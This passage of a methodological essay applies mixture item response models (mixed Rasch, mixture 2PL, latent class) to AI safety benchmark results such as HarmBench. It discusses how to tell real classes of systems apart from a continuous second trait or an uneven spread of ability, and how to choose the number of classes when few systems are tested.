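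The same data also passed a test of fit to a single Rasch scale, with a statistic of 7.16 where chance alone would give about 8. But the single scale understated the spread of the item difficulties, because the guessers blurred the differences between items. The true difficulties ran from −0.51 to 0.41. The estimates ran from −0.32 to 0.25 with the single scale and from −0.50 to 0.40 with the mixture model. Mislevy and Verhelst suggest that about 50 items, including very hard ones, would separate the classes much more sharply.

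### Rost's simulated tests

Rost tried the method on three simulated tables, each with 1,800 test-takers and ten items. In one table, two equal groups had reversed item difficulties, so the pooled items looked about equally hard. Starting from random values, the algorithm recovered both sets of difficulties in 50 rounds. It estimated the class sizes at 45.3% and 45.7%. The other 9% of test-takers passed all the items or none, and the method cannot assign them to a class.

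In another table, one Rasch scale held for everybody, so there were no classes to find. When Rost asked for three classes anyway, the algorithm returned three sizable ones, with 24%, 27% and 41% of the test-takers. The items had nearly the same order of difficulty in all three, which showed that the classes were not real groups. Somebody who saw only the percentages could easily have missed this. The one-class model also had the best AIC.

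The last table contained two groups with reversed item difficulties, one twice as large as the other, and a third group that answered as if guessing. When allowed three classes, the algorithm recovered all three groups. When allowed only two, it mixed the guessers into both of the other groups and distorted the difficulty estimates, especially in the smaller group. An evaluator who allows too few classes can therefore get wrong difficulties even for classes that exist.

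Rost tested the method under favourable conditions. There were 180 test-takers for every item, whereas the HarmBench table has about one system for every five items. The two classes also differed about as strongly as two classes can, because the order of item difficulty was completely reversed between them. Rost reports only one table of each kind, so we can't tell how often the method would fail on similar tables.

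### Theory and practice in the physics test

Rost also applied the model to real results from the ten-item physics test taken by 869 adults. A single Rasch scale did not fit them. On such a scale, the items' relative difficulties should be the same for high and low scorers, apart from chance. The test statistic for that comparison was 63, and anything above about 17 is significant at the 5% level. Six of the ten items fitted poorly, so dropping one or two of them would not have made the scale fit.

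The two-class mixed Rasch model put 46% of the adults in a class that found the theoretical items relatively easier and 36% in a class that found the practical items relatively easier. It could not classify the remaining 18%, made up of 150 people who passed no items and 8 who passed all ten.

However, a simple latent class model with four classes had a better AIC. It has 43 free parameters and the mixed Rasch model has 37. AIC adds a penalty of two points per parameter, so the latent class model must have fitted the responses well enough to outweigh a penalty 12 points larger. Rost took this to indicate that the test isn't really Rasch scalable, even when item difficulties can differ between groups.

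One possible reason is that the items differ in discrimination. On a Rasch scale, a given rise in ability must add the same amount to the log-odds of passing every item. The latent class model doesn't require this, so the pass rate can rise steeply on some items and gently on others between its lowest and highest classes.

The short test probably helped the latent class model too. *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (De Ayala, 2022) cites a proof that a latent class model with at least (n + 1)/2 classes can give the same difficulty estimates as a Rasch model for n items. That means six classes for ten items and 200 for HarmBench's 398, so on a ten-item test four classes can already approximate much of a scale.

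The result weakens the claim that people within each class differ only by their position on one Rasch scale, which would justify giving each person a single ability score. It doesn't count against the split between theory and practice, since both models found it.

### Systems that pass every item

Rost couldn't classify adults who passed every item or failed every item on a physics test, and such cases matter more on a safety test. There is only one way to pass every item, so given a perfect total score, the probability of that row of responses is exactly 1 in every class, whatever the item difficulties. The same is true of a system that fails every item. Rost left both groups out of the estimation.

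Most of the unclassified people on the physics test scored at the bottom, but the unclassified systems on a safety test are likely to score at the top, and the system under review for release may well be among them. If that system passes every item, the test gives no evidence about whether it resembles the systems that are weak on direct requests or the ones weak on contextual requests. Adding more systems to the table doesn't solve this problem.

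A system with a few failures is only slightly more informative, unless the classes differ greatly. Suppose a system passes 99 of 100 items on a balanced test and fails one contextual item. With the running example's difficulties of −2 and +2, its chance of belonging to class 1 is 0.982, although the one failure behind that figure could be a grading error. With difficulties of −0.25 and +0.25, the chance is only 0.62, and three failures on contextual items would raise it to 0.82.

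Some programs nevertheless report a class for a perfect score. De Ayala fitted two classes to the results of 1,174 students on a seven-item test about writing, using the version of the model that assumes a shape for the distribution of total scores. Students in the larger class averaged about 5 passes and those in the smaller class fewer than 2. The fitted model predicts 59.30 perfect scores in the larger class and 0.01 in the smaller one, so a student with seven passes would belong to the larger class with a probability above 0.999. This probability comes entirely from the total score, so it adds nothing to the pass rate, and it could be badly wrong if the assumed shape is wrong at the top of the range.

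An evaluator can also estimate a system's class probability from recorded facts about it. Frick and colleagues describe a version of the model in which class sizes depend on such facts, which for an AI system could include its developer or base model. If 90% of a developer's other systems belong to class 1, a new system from the same developer with a perfect score would get a class 1 probability of about 0.9. This can be a sensible starting assumption, but it is based on the developer's other systems and would be the same if the new system had been tested only on items it could not fail. To learn about the new system itself, the evaluator needs items hard enough that it fails some of them.

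### Different discriminations in each class

The mixture 2PL gives each item its own discrimination, as well as its own difficulty, in each class:

P(pass, given class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination in that class × (ability − difficulty in that class)))

Two classes can now differ in how well an item separates safer systems from less safe ones, even if the item is equally difficult for both. Cho and colleagues call this non-uniform DIF between latent groups.

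The mixture 2PL's extra parameters also protect against false classes, which the mixed Rasch model can report even when all systems belong to one population. Suppose two items have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination 2 and the second 0.5. Among systems that pass exactly one of them, the chance that it was the first is 0.82 at an ability of +1 and 0.18 at an ability of −1. The Rasch model requires this chance to be the same at every ability, so the mixed Rasch model may account for the pattern by creating one class for which the first item is easier and another for which the second is easier. This is a serious concern for safety tests, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination within each benchmark. The mixture 2PL can explain the same pattern without a second class. *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*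 (Sen, 2014) also found it less prone than the mixed Rasch model to report false classes when ability has an unusual distribution.

In the example, the chance depends on ability, so conditioning on the total score no longer removes ability from the calculation under the mixture 2PL. Fitting the model therefore requires assuming a distribution of ability in each class, usually a normal one, and averaging over it. With two classes and 398 items, the model needs about 1,600 parameters, twice as many as a mixed Rasch model with the same assumption about ability. On safety tests, the mixture 2PL is more believable than the mixed Rasch model but harder to estimate. If a class appears under the mixed Rasch model but disappears under the mixture 2PL, unequal discriminations are a likely explanation.

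### Difficulties predicted from a theory

Mislevy and Verhelst (1990) model the same kind of mixture, but they start from a theory of how people might solve the items and use it to predict which items each class should find hard. Rost's algorithm finds the classes without such a theory, and the evaluator has to interpret them afterwards.

In Mislevy and Verhelst's example, a test-taker sees a drawing of an object and must decide whether a second drawing shows the same object rotated. Some people rotate the object mentally, which gets harder as the angle increases. Others compare the drawings feature by feature, which gets harder as the number of features increases. Mislevy and Verhelst designed three items whose order of difficulty for people using one strategy is the reverse of the order for people using the other.

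| Item | Rotation | Features to match | Difficulty for people who rotate | Difficulty for people who compare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 degrees | 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 120 degrees | 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180 degrees | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Each column of difficulties follows from a formula with two numbers. For people who rotate, every extra 60 degrees adds 1.0 to the difficulty, and for people who compare features, every extra feature adds 1.5.

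Suppose three-quarters of people use rotation and the rest compare features, and somebody fails item 1 but passes items 2 and 3. Mislevy and Verhelst use a normal distribution of ability for each strategy and calculate that the chance this person compares features rises from 0.25 to 0.72. Rost's conditioning step gives almost the same answer, 0.74, because among people with two passes, this pattern has a probability of 0.79 for those who compare features and 0.09 for those who rotate. The small difference comes from the total score, since two passes are slightly less common among people who compare features.

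For a small table of AI systems, the main attraction is having fewer parameters to estimate. If an evaluator had reason to think that difficulty on HarmBench depends only on whether an item is a direct, contextual or copyright request, each class would need three numbers instead of 398 difficulties. The evaluator would also know how to interpret the classes, having specified in advance what distinguishes them. But direct requests certainly differ in difficulty from one another, and a formula that ignores those differences will fit badly. A workable theory would need more features, such as the type of harm and the amount of surrounding context, and evidence that they predict which items systems fail.

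The approach also assumes that each person uses the same strategy on every item. Mislevy and Verhelst recognise that people may switch, and suggest adding a class for those who use whichever strategy suits the item better. Finally, the test must contain items that are hard under one strategy and easy under the other. Mislevy and Verhelst observe that designers of conventional tests try to avoid such items because they make the overall score less reliable. If a safety test was shortened to measure a single scale efficiently, these items may have been removed for the same reason.

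## Telling classes apart from a second trait or an uneven spread of ability

A mixed Rasch model with two classes can fit a table of results better than a single Rasch scale even when there are not two kinds of system. The fit can improve because the systems' abilities bunch together, because systems differ by degree on a second trait, or because a shared template or a judge's mistakes link the results on several items. An evaluator has to rule out each of these explanations separately before concluding that there are two kinds of system.

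### Classes that differ only in ability

A leaderboard could have half its systems at ability −1.5 and half at +1.5, perhaps because only some developers trained theirs to refuse. If all 100 items have difficulty 0 for every system, the less safe systems pass about 18 items and the safer ones about 82. Under a normal distribution of ability with the same spread, about a fifth of systems would pass between 40 and 60 items, but here almost none do. A model with two classes therefore fits far better than one that assumes a normal distribution, even though each item is equally hard in both classes and one ability scale describes every system correctly.

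Wallin and Huang show that responses can never separate these two descriptions. If the item difficulties are the same in both classes, then P(row | ability), the chance of a row of results at a given ability, is also the same in both. Let f1 and f2 be the distributions of ability in the two classes. Averaging over ability within each class gives

P(row) = size 1 × ∫ P(row | ability) f1(ability) d(ability) + size 2 × ∫ P(row | ability) f2(ability) d(ability)

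Both integrals contain the same P(row | ability), so they combine into one:

P(row) = ∫ P(row | ability) × [size 1 × f1(ability) + size 2 × f2(ability)] d(ability)

The expression in square brackets is a single distribution of ability, with two humps if the classes are far apart. The second formula therefore describes one class with an uneven distribution. It gives every possible row the same probability as the first formula, so testing more systems or more items wouldn't help tell one class from two.

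The same holds for a class in which every item is harder by the same amount, because under the Rasch model that is just a lower ability. To find out whether the items really work differently, Wallin and Huang suggest comparing three models:

| Model | Distribution of ability | Item difficulties | What a better fit than the previous model suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRT | one, usually normal | same for all systems | |
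| Classes that differ only in ability | one for each class | same for all systems | ability is not normally distributed |
| Classes that also differ in difficulty | one for each class | some differ between classes | some items are relatively harder for some systems |

An evaluator who skips the middle model could mistake two humps in ability for two sets of weaknesses.

A more flexible distribution of ability can replace the middle model. In *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to reshape a normal distribution into one that can be skewed or have several peaks. In their simulations, this improved the estimates of both traits and item parameters when the true distribution wasn't normal. They list ceiling effects, which many safety tests have, among the causes of such distributions. However, their method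 is meant for large data sets, and a table of 81 systems is small.

Rost's original model makes no assumption about the distribution of ability, so adding a second class with the same difficulties cannot improve its fit. Adding such a class can improve the fit of the simpler version, which assumes a shape for the distribution of total scores.

### A second trait with two ends

Differences in item difficulty don't establish classes either. In the running example, direct requests have difficulty −2 for class 1 and +2 for class 2, and contextual requests have the reverse. Let c be +1 for a system in class 1 and −1 for a system in class 2. One formula then covers both classes:

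log-odds of a pass = ability − average difficulty + weight × c

The average difficulty is the mean of an item's two difficulties, and the weight is half the amount by which the item is harder for class 2. Here all the averages are 0, and the weights are +2 for direct items and −2 for contextual ones. Any two-class mixed Rasch model can be rewritten this way, so it is also a model with a second trait, c, that takes only two values. Class and trait models differ in whether they allow systems to have values of c between those two.

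Every system in the running example has ability 0, so this is the same one-dimensional 2PL that reproduced the table earlier, with discriminations of +2 and −2. One end of its scale represents resistance to direct requests, and the other represents resistance to contextual ones.

Now suppose c varies continuously, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights are about +3.4 and −3.4. Half the systems still pass each item. The correlation is still +0.58 between two direct items and −0.58 between a direct and a contextual item. Nobody could tell this trait from the two classes using only pass rates and correlations.

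In this case, whole rows do distinguish a continuous trait from two classes. About a fifth of systems pass between 15 and 35 of the 50 direct items if the trait is continuous, but only about one in 2,000 does if there are two classes. In a table of 81 systems, we would therefore expect about 17 in that range with a continuous trait and none with two classes.

Real contrasts are likely to be weaker. With difficulties of −0.25 and +0.25 instead of −2 and +2, the two classes pass 28 and 22 direct items on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and their combined scores form a single peak. Subtracting contextual passes from direct passes separates the classes better, but the dip between the two peaks is only about 13% deep, far too shallow to see with 81 systems.

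Some safety studies rule out a two-ended trait before looking at the data. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* allows only positive discriminations. This is reasonable, because a negative one would mean that safer systems fail an item more often. But a model with that constraint, fitted to the running example, could at best give steep curves to one kind of request and nearly flat curves to the other. The evaluator might then drop the flat items as uninformative, although they separate the classes as well as the steep ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found loadings of opposite sign for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, so the model is worth fitting at least once without the constraint.

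### When classes and factors imply the same correlations

The match between classes and a continuous trait is a general result. Bartholomew (1987) and Molenaar and von Eye (1994) showed that a model with a given number of classes implies the same pattern of covariances as a factor model with one factor fewer. For two classes, the reason is short:

covariance of two items = size 1 × size 2 × gap on the first item × gap on the second item

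In a two-class model, the covariance between two items is the product of the two class shares and the difference between the classes' pass rates on each item. For two direct items in the running example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.144. Dividing by each item's variance of 0.25 gives the correlation of 0.58. A one-factor model also makes each covariance a product of one number per item, so it can reproduce the same figures. Reproducing the covariances from three classes generally takes two factors.

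Real classes can look like a continuous trait in the data. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a paper on people's answers to meaningless survey questions, simulated 200 respondents in four unordered classes, each with its own careless way of answering ten items. The data had high internal consistency and fitted a single-factor model perfectly, although no respondent had a position on any continuous trait.

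Heinen made a similar connection for pass/fail items in a 1996 book on latent class and discrete latent trait models. If ability can take only a few fixed values, an IRT model is a latent class model whose pass probabilities must follow the item curves. Three classes are enough to match the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of a standard normal distribution, if they have abilities of −1.73, 0 and +1.73 and contain a sixth, two-thirds and a sixth of the systems.

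The models do differ once they are fitted to whole rows. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, studied fitting two classes by maximum likelihood to data produced by a single normally distributed factor. The two classes match the variances but underestimate the covariances. An evaluator would see correlations left over within the classes and might add a third class and then a fourth. The result is for continuous scores, so it is only a guide to what would happen with passes and failures.

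Rijmen and De Boeck worked out the relationship for the mixed Rasch model. Suppose each system has one ability for direct requests and another for contextual ones. Call the average of the two its overall ability, and half the difference between them h. Then

log-odds on a direct item = overall ability + h − difficulty

log-odds on a contextual item = overall ability − h − difficulty

Systems with the same h form a class in which all direct items are easier by h and all contextual items harder by h. If h is continuous, there are infinitely many such classes, and the two-trait model is exactly a mixed Rasch model with a continuous mixture. In their simulations, Rijmen and De Boeck still found this pattern when they fitted only two classes.

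Such classes could easily arise on HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.785 between abilities on direct and contextual requests. If each ability had a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit, h, which is half the difference between them, would have a standard deviation of about 0.33. Two equal classes with h at +0.33 and −0.33 would have the same standard deviation. Direct items would be 0.66 log-odds easier in one class than in the other, and contextual items 0.66 harder, even if the systems did not fall into two groups.

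An evaluator should therefore check how the difference in difficulty between two fitted classes varies across items. If it is nearly constant within each item type, a second trait is an obvious alternative to separate classes. The running example shows this pattern, and the split between short and long texts in Baghaei and Carstensen's reading test roughly does too. An irregular pattern would be evidence against one trait per item type, but not against a trait that affects some items more than others.

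### Ordered and crossing profiles

A class's profile is the list of its pass rates on each item. Only some pairs of profiles are compatible with a single scale, as this invented table shows.

| Profiles | Direct items: pass rate in class 1 and class 2 | Contextual items: pass rate in class 1 and class 2 | Class 1's lead in log-odds, direct and contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.88 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.12 | 2 and 2 |
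| Ordered but not parallel | 0.88 and 0.73 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1 and 4 |
| Crossing | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 4 and −4 |

Two classes with parallel profiles could be at different positions on one Rasch scale. If the profiles are ordered but not parallel, a 2PL model can still place both classes on one scale by giving contextual items four times the discrimination of direct ones. If the profiles cross, the classes cannot be placed on any single scale where the chance of passing each item rises with ability.

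Rost states that if every item's pass rate rises with a single ability, the latent classes must be ordered, and vice versa. An evaluator can therefore use the simple latent class model to check whether one scale could be enough, without assuming anything about the shape of the item curves. Croon, Heinen and others developed versions of the model that force the classes into order, so an evaluator can fit the classes with and without that restriction and compare predictions on held-out responses. Two or three simple classes are usually too few for this check. On Rost's physics test, the profiles crossed only when he allowed a fourth class.

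The check has to use pass rates, because item difficulties from a mixed Rasch model appear to cross whenever they differ between classes. The model sets the average difficulty in each class to zero, so an item that is relatively harder in one class must be balanced by others that are relatively easier. For example, on a test with equal numbers of direct and contextual items, the ordered but non-parallel classes in the table would have difficulties of 0 for all items in class 1, and −1.5 for direct items and +1.5 for contextual items in class 2. A plot of these difficulties shows direct items as harder for class 1, although class 1 passes them more often.

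Some crossing is also due to chance. Suppose 30 systems belong to class 1, with a true pass rate of 0.85 on an item, and 15 belong to class 2, with a true pass rate of 0.75. The observed pass rates will be in the opposite order about a fifth of the time. If all 398 HarmBench items were like this, class 2 would appear to do better on roughly 80 of them. Looking for crossing between types of item chosen in advance is safer than counting individual items that cross.

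### Criteria for categories and dimensions

In 2005, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton proposed a more systematic approach for groups whose members are known. Hidegkuti and De Boeck extended it to latent classes in *The DIMCAT methodology*. Researchers use the framework to determine whether the members of a class are alike or differ in degree, and whether the classes differ only in degree or also in kind. Classes differ in kind if their profiles aren't parallel, or if the items that best separate members differ between classes.

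| | Members of a class are alike | Members of a class differ in degree |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles are parallel | hybrid: ordered latent classes | dimension-like: one Rasch scale |
| Profiles are not parallel | category-like: the running example | hybrid: the mixed Rasch model |

By these criteria, the mixed Rasch model isn't purely categorical even when its classes are real. Hidegkuti and De Boeck stress that all the distinctions are matters of degree, since profiles can be slightly or very non-parallel.

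De Boeck, Wilson and Acton also set aside differences that come from circumstances rather than from the nature of the category. For example, people with an antisocial personality disorder tend to have different life events from other people, but this is weak evidence that the disorder is a category. An AI equivalent would be a group of systems with a low limit on response length. If the limit cuts off their answers to long contextual items and the judge marks the truncated answers as failures, their profile will differ from other systems' for a reason that has little to do with safety.

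To apply the criteria, the evaluator fits a model for each combination and compares the fit. Hidegkuti and De Boeck tested this method on simulated tables with ten items and two categories of 100, 300 or 500 people each. They made the profiles non-parallel by shifting two items by one log-odds unit in opposite directions. When category membership was known, AIC selected the right model very reliably in all eight comparisons. BIC did so in six, but did badly in the two that concerned discriminations. The results were similar when the categories were latent, except that AIC also did rather poorly in one comparison.

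These results are encouraging but don't settle the choice between classes and a second trait. The simulated people differed on only one trait within each category, so the simulations didn't test whether the method would mistake a second continuous trait for categories. Rijmen and De Boeck's result suggests it easily could, because two traits produce the kind of non-parallel profiles that the framework treats as category-like.

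### Items whose results are linked

A shared template can produce a class even when no second trait runs through the whole test. Suppose ten of 100 items use the same role-play template, and 20% of systems misread it and fail all ten. The other systems pass each of these items 90% of the time, so each item's overall pass rate is 72%. If failures were independent, about three systems in a million would fail all ten. A mixture model will readily put the 20% that do in their own class.

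The class correctly describes these systems' results on those ten items, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a general type of system. An evaluator can refit the model with only one item from each template, or put the same ten requests into different templates, and see whether the class still appears. Regrading with a second judge, as described earlier, is the equivalent check for judge errors.

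The model can also allow for linked items. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* examines models that estimate correlations between items within a class instead of fixing them at zero. If one class with a few linked items fits the table as well as two classes do, the second class isn't needed. With few systems, though, the evaluator can estimate only a handful of these correlations and should choose them in advance, based on which items share a template or source document.

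Adding classes does little to fix any of these problems. Wallin and Huang point out that it cannot by itself repair a model that leaves out a relevant trait. They also cite work in which items with asymmetric response curves seemed to work differently in different groups only because the fitted model assumed symmetric curves.

### Real kinds or a convenient summary

The case that classes are real kinds is strongest when their members respond by different processes. Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2018), in *General mixture item response models with different item response structures*, discuss survey questions with a middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree". Some people choose it to express a position between agreement and disagreement, and others choose it to avoid answering. Tijmstra and colleagues argue that the two groups differ in how they use the option, not in how often, and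 that they need models with different structures.

AI systems could differ in a similar way. One might refuse because a separate filter blocks certain words before the request reaches the model, while another refuses because of its model's training. Rephrasing a request would then affect the two differently. To follow Tijmstra and colleagues, an evaluator would have to specify a model for each process before fitting the mixture.

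On the other view, classes are a practical way to describe variation, whatever its source. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, call their classes "model-based response groups" and argue that these are useful even without clear labels, because ignoring the differences between them can bias the estimated distribution of the trait and any comparison based on it. A safety evaluator might similarly argue that a single ranking is misleading when two groups of systems fail different items, even if some systems fall between the groups.

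This is a good argument for using classes in the analysis but a poor one for naming them, because a reader told that a system "belongs to the context-weak class" will expect it to resemble other members in ways the test didn't measure. If the class is only one end of a continuum, membership gives no grounds for that expectation beyond the system's position on the trait, and systems just either side of the dividing line may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of their own classes.

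Classes and continuous variation can occur together. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) reviews the debate over whether psychiatric disorders are categorical or continuous, and concludes that the two hypotheses are "not mutually exclusive or exhaustive". It discusses models in which people vary by degree within categories, models in which a person belongs partly to several categories, and theories under which a disorder is continuous for some people and categorical for others.

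### Evidence from outside the table

A gap between groups of systems is evidence for classes if it appears on the contrast that separates the classes, such as direct passes minus contextual passes. A gap only in overall ability would be explained by an uneven spread of ability within a single class. Even a clear gap may reflect which systems were tested. If 20 systems descend from one base model and 20 from another, the gap may exist only because nobody included a third family. Testing systems from new families is therefore a better check than testing more relatives of the old ones.

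New items give a stronger test of whether systems differ by class or along a continuous trait. Suppose one system passes 44 direct items and 6 contextual ones, and another passes 48 and 2. If both belong to a class whose members are alike, they differ only by chance, and each should pass about 44 of 50 new direct items. If the contrast between direct and contextual results reflects a continuous trait, the second system should pass about 48 again. An evaluator can approximate this test without new items by splitting the existing items in half. If the trait is continuous, then among systems of the same class with similar total scores, those with a larger contrast in one half should also have a larger contrast in the other.

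A real class should also help predict results on types of item that weren't used to find it. The evaluator could give the systems harmful requests in verse or in computer code, then predict the results from each system's direct and contextual scores. The class carries information beyond the two scores if adding its label improves the predictions for systems left out of the fitting; otherwise, the scores are enough.

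Training records can support an interpretation of the classes, particularly if someone uses them to predict the classes before seeing the results. But a match doesn't show that the classes are discrete, because training can also vary by degree. For example, one developer may have used a few disguised requests in safety training and another many thousands.

Borsboom and colleagues recommend experimental manipulation as one way to advance the debate over classes and continuous traits, and it is much easier with AI models than with patients. A developer could train copies of one base model on increasing shares of disguised harmful requests and test each copy. A steady rise in contextual passes would favour a continuous trait, while a sudden jump from one profile to the other would favour classes. Evaluators with access only to open-weight models could merge a member of each class in different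 proportions. Merged models with intermediate profiles would show that positions between the classes are possible, but not that they are common among systems in use.

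## Choosing the number of classes when there are few systems

Most evaluators cannot retrain a model or read its developer's training records, so they have to judge from the table of results whether to add a second class. The usual procedure is to fit one class, then two, then three, and keep the number that best balances fit against complexity. Psychometricians developed this procedure for tests with hundreds or thousands of respondents. There seems to be no published mixed Rasch analysis of an AI safety test, so an evaluator who tries one has to borrow rules of thumb from human testing, where there are far more respondents.

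### What a second class has to gain

A model's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole table. The best two-class fit can never have a lower log-likelihood than the one-class fit, because two classes with identical difficulties reproduce the one-class model. AIC and BIC therefore charge for each parameter:

AIC = 2 × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

BIC = ln(systems) × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

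The model with the lower AIC or BIC is preferred. An extra parameter lowers AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 81 systems, it lowers BIC if the increase is more than ln(81)/2, or about 2.2.

By Rost's count, a two-class model of HarmBench's 398 items has 1,589 parameters, 794 more than a one-class model. The second class would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 794 to lower the AIC, and by more than about 1,745 to lower the BIC. The Rasch model that Stewart and colleagues fitted has a log-loss of about 0.31 per response, or roughly 10,000 over the whole table, so the second class would have to remove more than a sixth of that total to lower the BIC.

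Both criteria would easily choose two classes in the running example of direct and contextual requests. On a balanced test of 398 items with 81 systems, two classes with difficulties of −2 and +2 raise the log-likelihood by about 10,500. With difficulties of −0.25 and +0.25, the true difference adds only about 250, and fitting chance variation might add another 250. Both criteria would then wrongly choose one class. Eighty-one systems are too few to justify 794 parameters, even though anybody who knew the difficulties could put more than 99% of the systems in the right class from their 398 responses.

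### Many starts, and classes made of noise

An evaluator should run the EM algorithm from at least 50 random starts and compare the results. Some programs instead choose the starting point from the data. Wallin and Huang, for example, start their model for graded responses from clusters of people with similar estimated abilities. That would not help in the running example, where every system has the same ability.

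Before comparing two runs, the evaluator has to match their class numbers. Suppose one run puts 50 of 81 systems in class 1 and 31 in class 2, and another puts 33 in class 1 and 48 in class 2. Only four systems have the same class number in both runs, but if the evaluator swaps the numbers in the second run, 77 do. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, number the classes by size, but two classes of 41 and 40 systems could easily switch order from one run to the next. It is safer to try every matching and keep the one that gives the most systems the same class number in both runs.

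Agreement between runs matters more for AI tables than for human ones, because a table with many items and few systems can produce convincing classes from noise. Suppose a single Rasch scale fits perfectly, and an evaluator splits the 81 systems into two random halves and estimates all 398 difficulties separately in each half. Each system supplies about 1/40 of its half's data on every item. Over 398 items, this adds roughly 398/40, or 10, to the log-odds that a typical system belongs to its own half, which gives odds of around 20,000 to 1. Nearly nine in ten systems would have a membership probability above 0.99, even though the classes were random. The algorithm can settle near such a split, and a run from another start can settle near a different one.

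In Rost's simulated tests, which had ten items and 900 people in each group, the same effect is 10/900, or about 0.01. High membership probabilities are therefore reasonable evidence of well-separated classes when a short test has many respondents, but they are almost no evidence of this on HarmBench.

For a wide table, a better check is to leave out one system and its close relatives, estimate the difficulties from the rest, and classify the left-out system twice, using a different random half of the items each time. If the classes are noise, the two classifications will agree about half the time. In the weaker version of the running example, they would agree for about 80% of systems. A continuous second trait would also produce agreement, so this check can rule out noise but cannot show that the systems fall into separate kinds.

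### Simulating what one class would produce

Statisticians usually compare a model with a larger one that contains it by doubling the gain in log-likelihood and looking the result up in a chi-square distribution. Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014), in *Rasch Mixture Models for DIF Detection*, point out that the conditions for this likelihood-ratio test do not hold when the models differ in their number of classes. The test requires the one-class model to correspond to a single setting of the two-class model's parameters, but it corresponds to infinitely many, because the second class can have size zero and any difficulties, or the same difficulties as the first class and any size. The algorithm also chooses among a very large number of ways to split the systems, so noise alone can produce a larger gain than the chi-square distribution allows for.

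An evaluator can find out what noise produces by simulation, with a procedure known as the bootstrap likelihood-ratio test:

1. Fit one class and two classes to the real table, and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Use the one-class fit to simulate a new table with the same number of systems and items, and the same blanks.
3. Fit both models to the simulated table, with as many random starts as for the real one, and record the gain.
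4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 99 times.
5. Count the simulated gains that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of simulated tables plus 1.

If three of 99 simulated gains match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If the evaluator accepts two classes, the same procedure can compare two with three by simulating from the fitted two-class model. Sen cites a 2007 comparison by Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén in which this test did better than the ordinary likelihood-ratio test at finding the right number of classes in several kinds of mixture model.

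The test depends on how well the one-class model used for the simulation matches the real data. If the simulated tables come from a Rasch model but the real items differ in discrimination, the gain in the real data will be larger than in the simulated tables even if there is only one class. Sen also describes work by Alexeev, Templin and Cohen in which one highly discriminating item was enough to create a second class in a mixed Rasch analysis. For safety tests, where discriminations vary about tenfold, the simulation should use a 2PL and reproduce the actual spread of ability, including any humps and any crowding near the top.

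### False classes from the shape of the ability distribution

In a dissertation, Sen measured how often an unusual spread of ability leads to a false class. Sen simulated tests on which every item worked the same way for everybody, with 600 or 2,000 people, 10 or 28 items, and abilities drawn from one of five distributions. For each combination, Sen fitted one-class and two-class models to 50 simulated datasets, assuming normally distributed ability. The next table shows how often BIC wrongly preferred two classes on the 28-item test.

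| True distribution of ability | Mixed Rasch, 600 people | Mixed Rasch, 2,000 people | Mixture 2PL, 600 people | Mixture 2PL, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skewed | 0% | 0% | 2% | 52% |
| Uniform | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two humps | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The mixture 2PL was more robust than the mixed Rasch model when ability was uniform or had two humps. But with skewed ability and 2,000 people, the mixture 2PL found a false class in half the tables, while the mixed Rasch model found none. In safety tests, abilities could easily bunch into two groups or crowd near the top, so either model could find a false class. An evaluator should therefore fit both models and doubt a class that appears in only one of them.

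False classes were more common with more respondents, because BIC then has enough data to detect that ability is not normally distributed. They were also more common on short tests. With ten items, 2,000 people and perfectly normal ability, BIC chose two classes in 22% of mixed Rasch analyses and AIC did so in all of them. Even on the 28-item test, AIC chose the wrong number of classes in 30% of analyses. AIC rarely did better than BIC in Sen's results, and there is little reason to use it for a table with 2,000 rows. The choice is harder for 81 rows, because BIC would also miss many real classes.

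A mixed Rasch analysis does not have to assume that ability is normally distributed. Frick and colleagues compared three ways to model the total scores. Rost's version has a separate probability for every total score, and a simpler version uses a mean and a spread for each class. Their new version gives all classes the same distribution of total scores. That distribution then cancels out of the membership probabilities, so the model can separate the classes only by which items a system passes.

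The simulated tests had 500 people and 20 items, and BIC was used to choose between one, two and three classes. When there were two real classes, they differed on only two items. One was harder for the second class and the other was easier, by up to 4 log-odds units. In some simulations, the people also fell into a high-ability and a low-ability group, up to 4 units apart.

| Treatment of total scores | Extra score parameters for a second class | False classes when ability has one hump | False classes when ability has two humps | Real classes found at a shift of 4 units |
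|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probability for each score | 18 | about 7% | seldom | about 30% |
| Mean and spread in each class | 2 | under 1% | up to 53% | nearly all |
| Same distribution in all classes | 0 | under 1% | 0.2% at most | nearly all |

Rost's version missed most of the real classes because BIC penalizes its 18 extra score parameters, which did not improve the fit. The mean-and-spread version cannot describe a distribution with two humps using one class, so it adds a second. Having the classes share one distribution avoids both problems and is the best starting point for a safety test. This loses some information when the classes also differ in overall ability, but in these simulations it still found such classes once the difference reached about 2 units.

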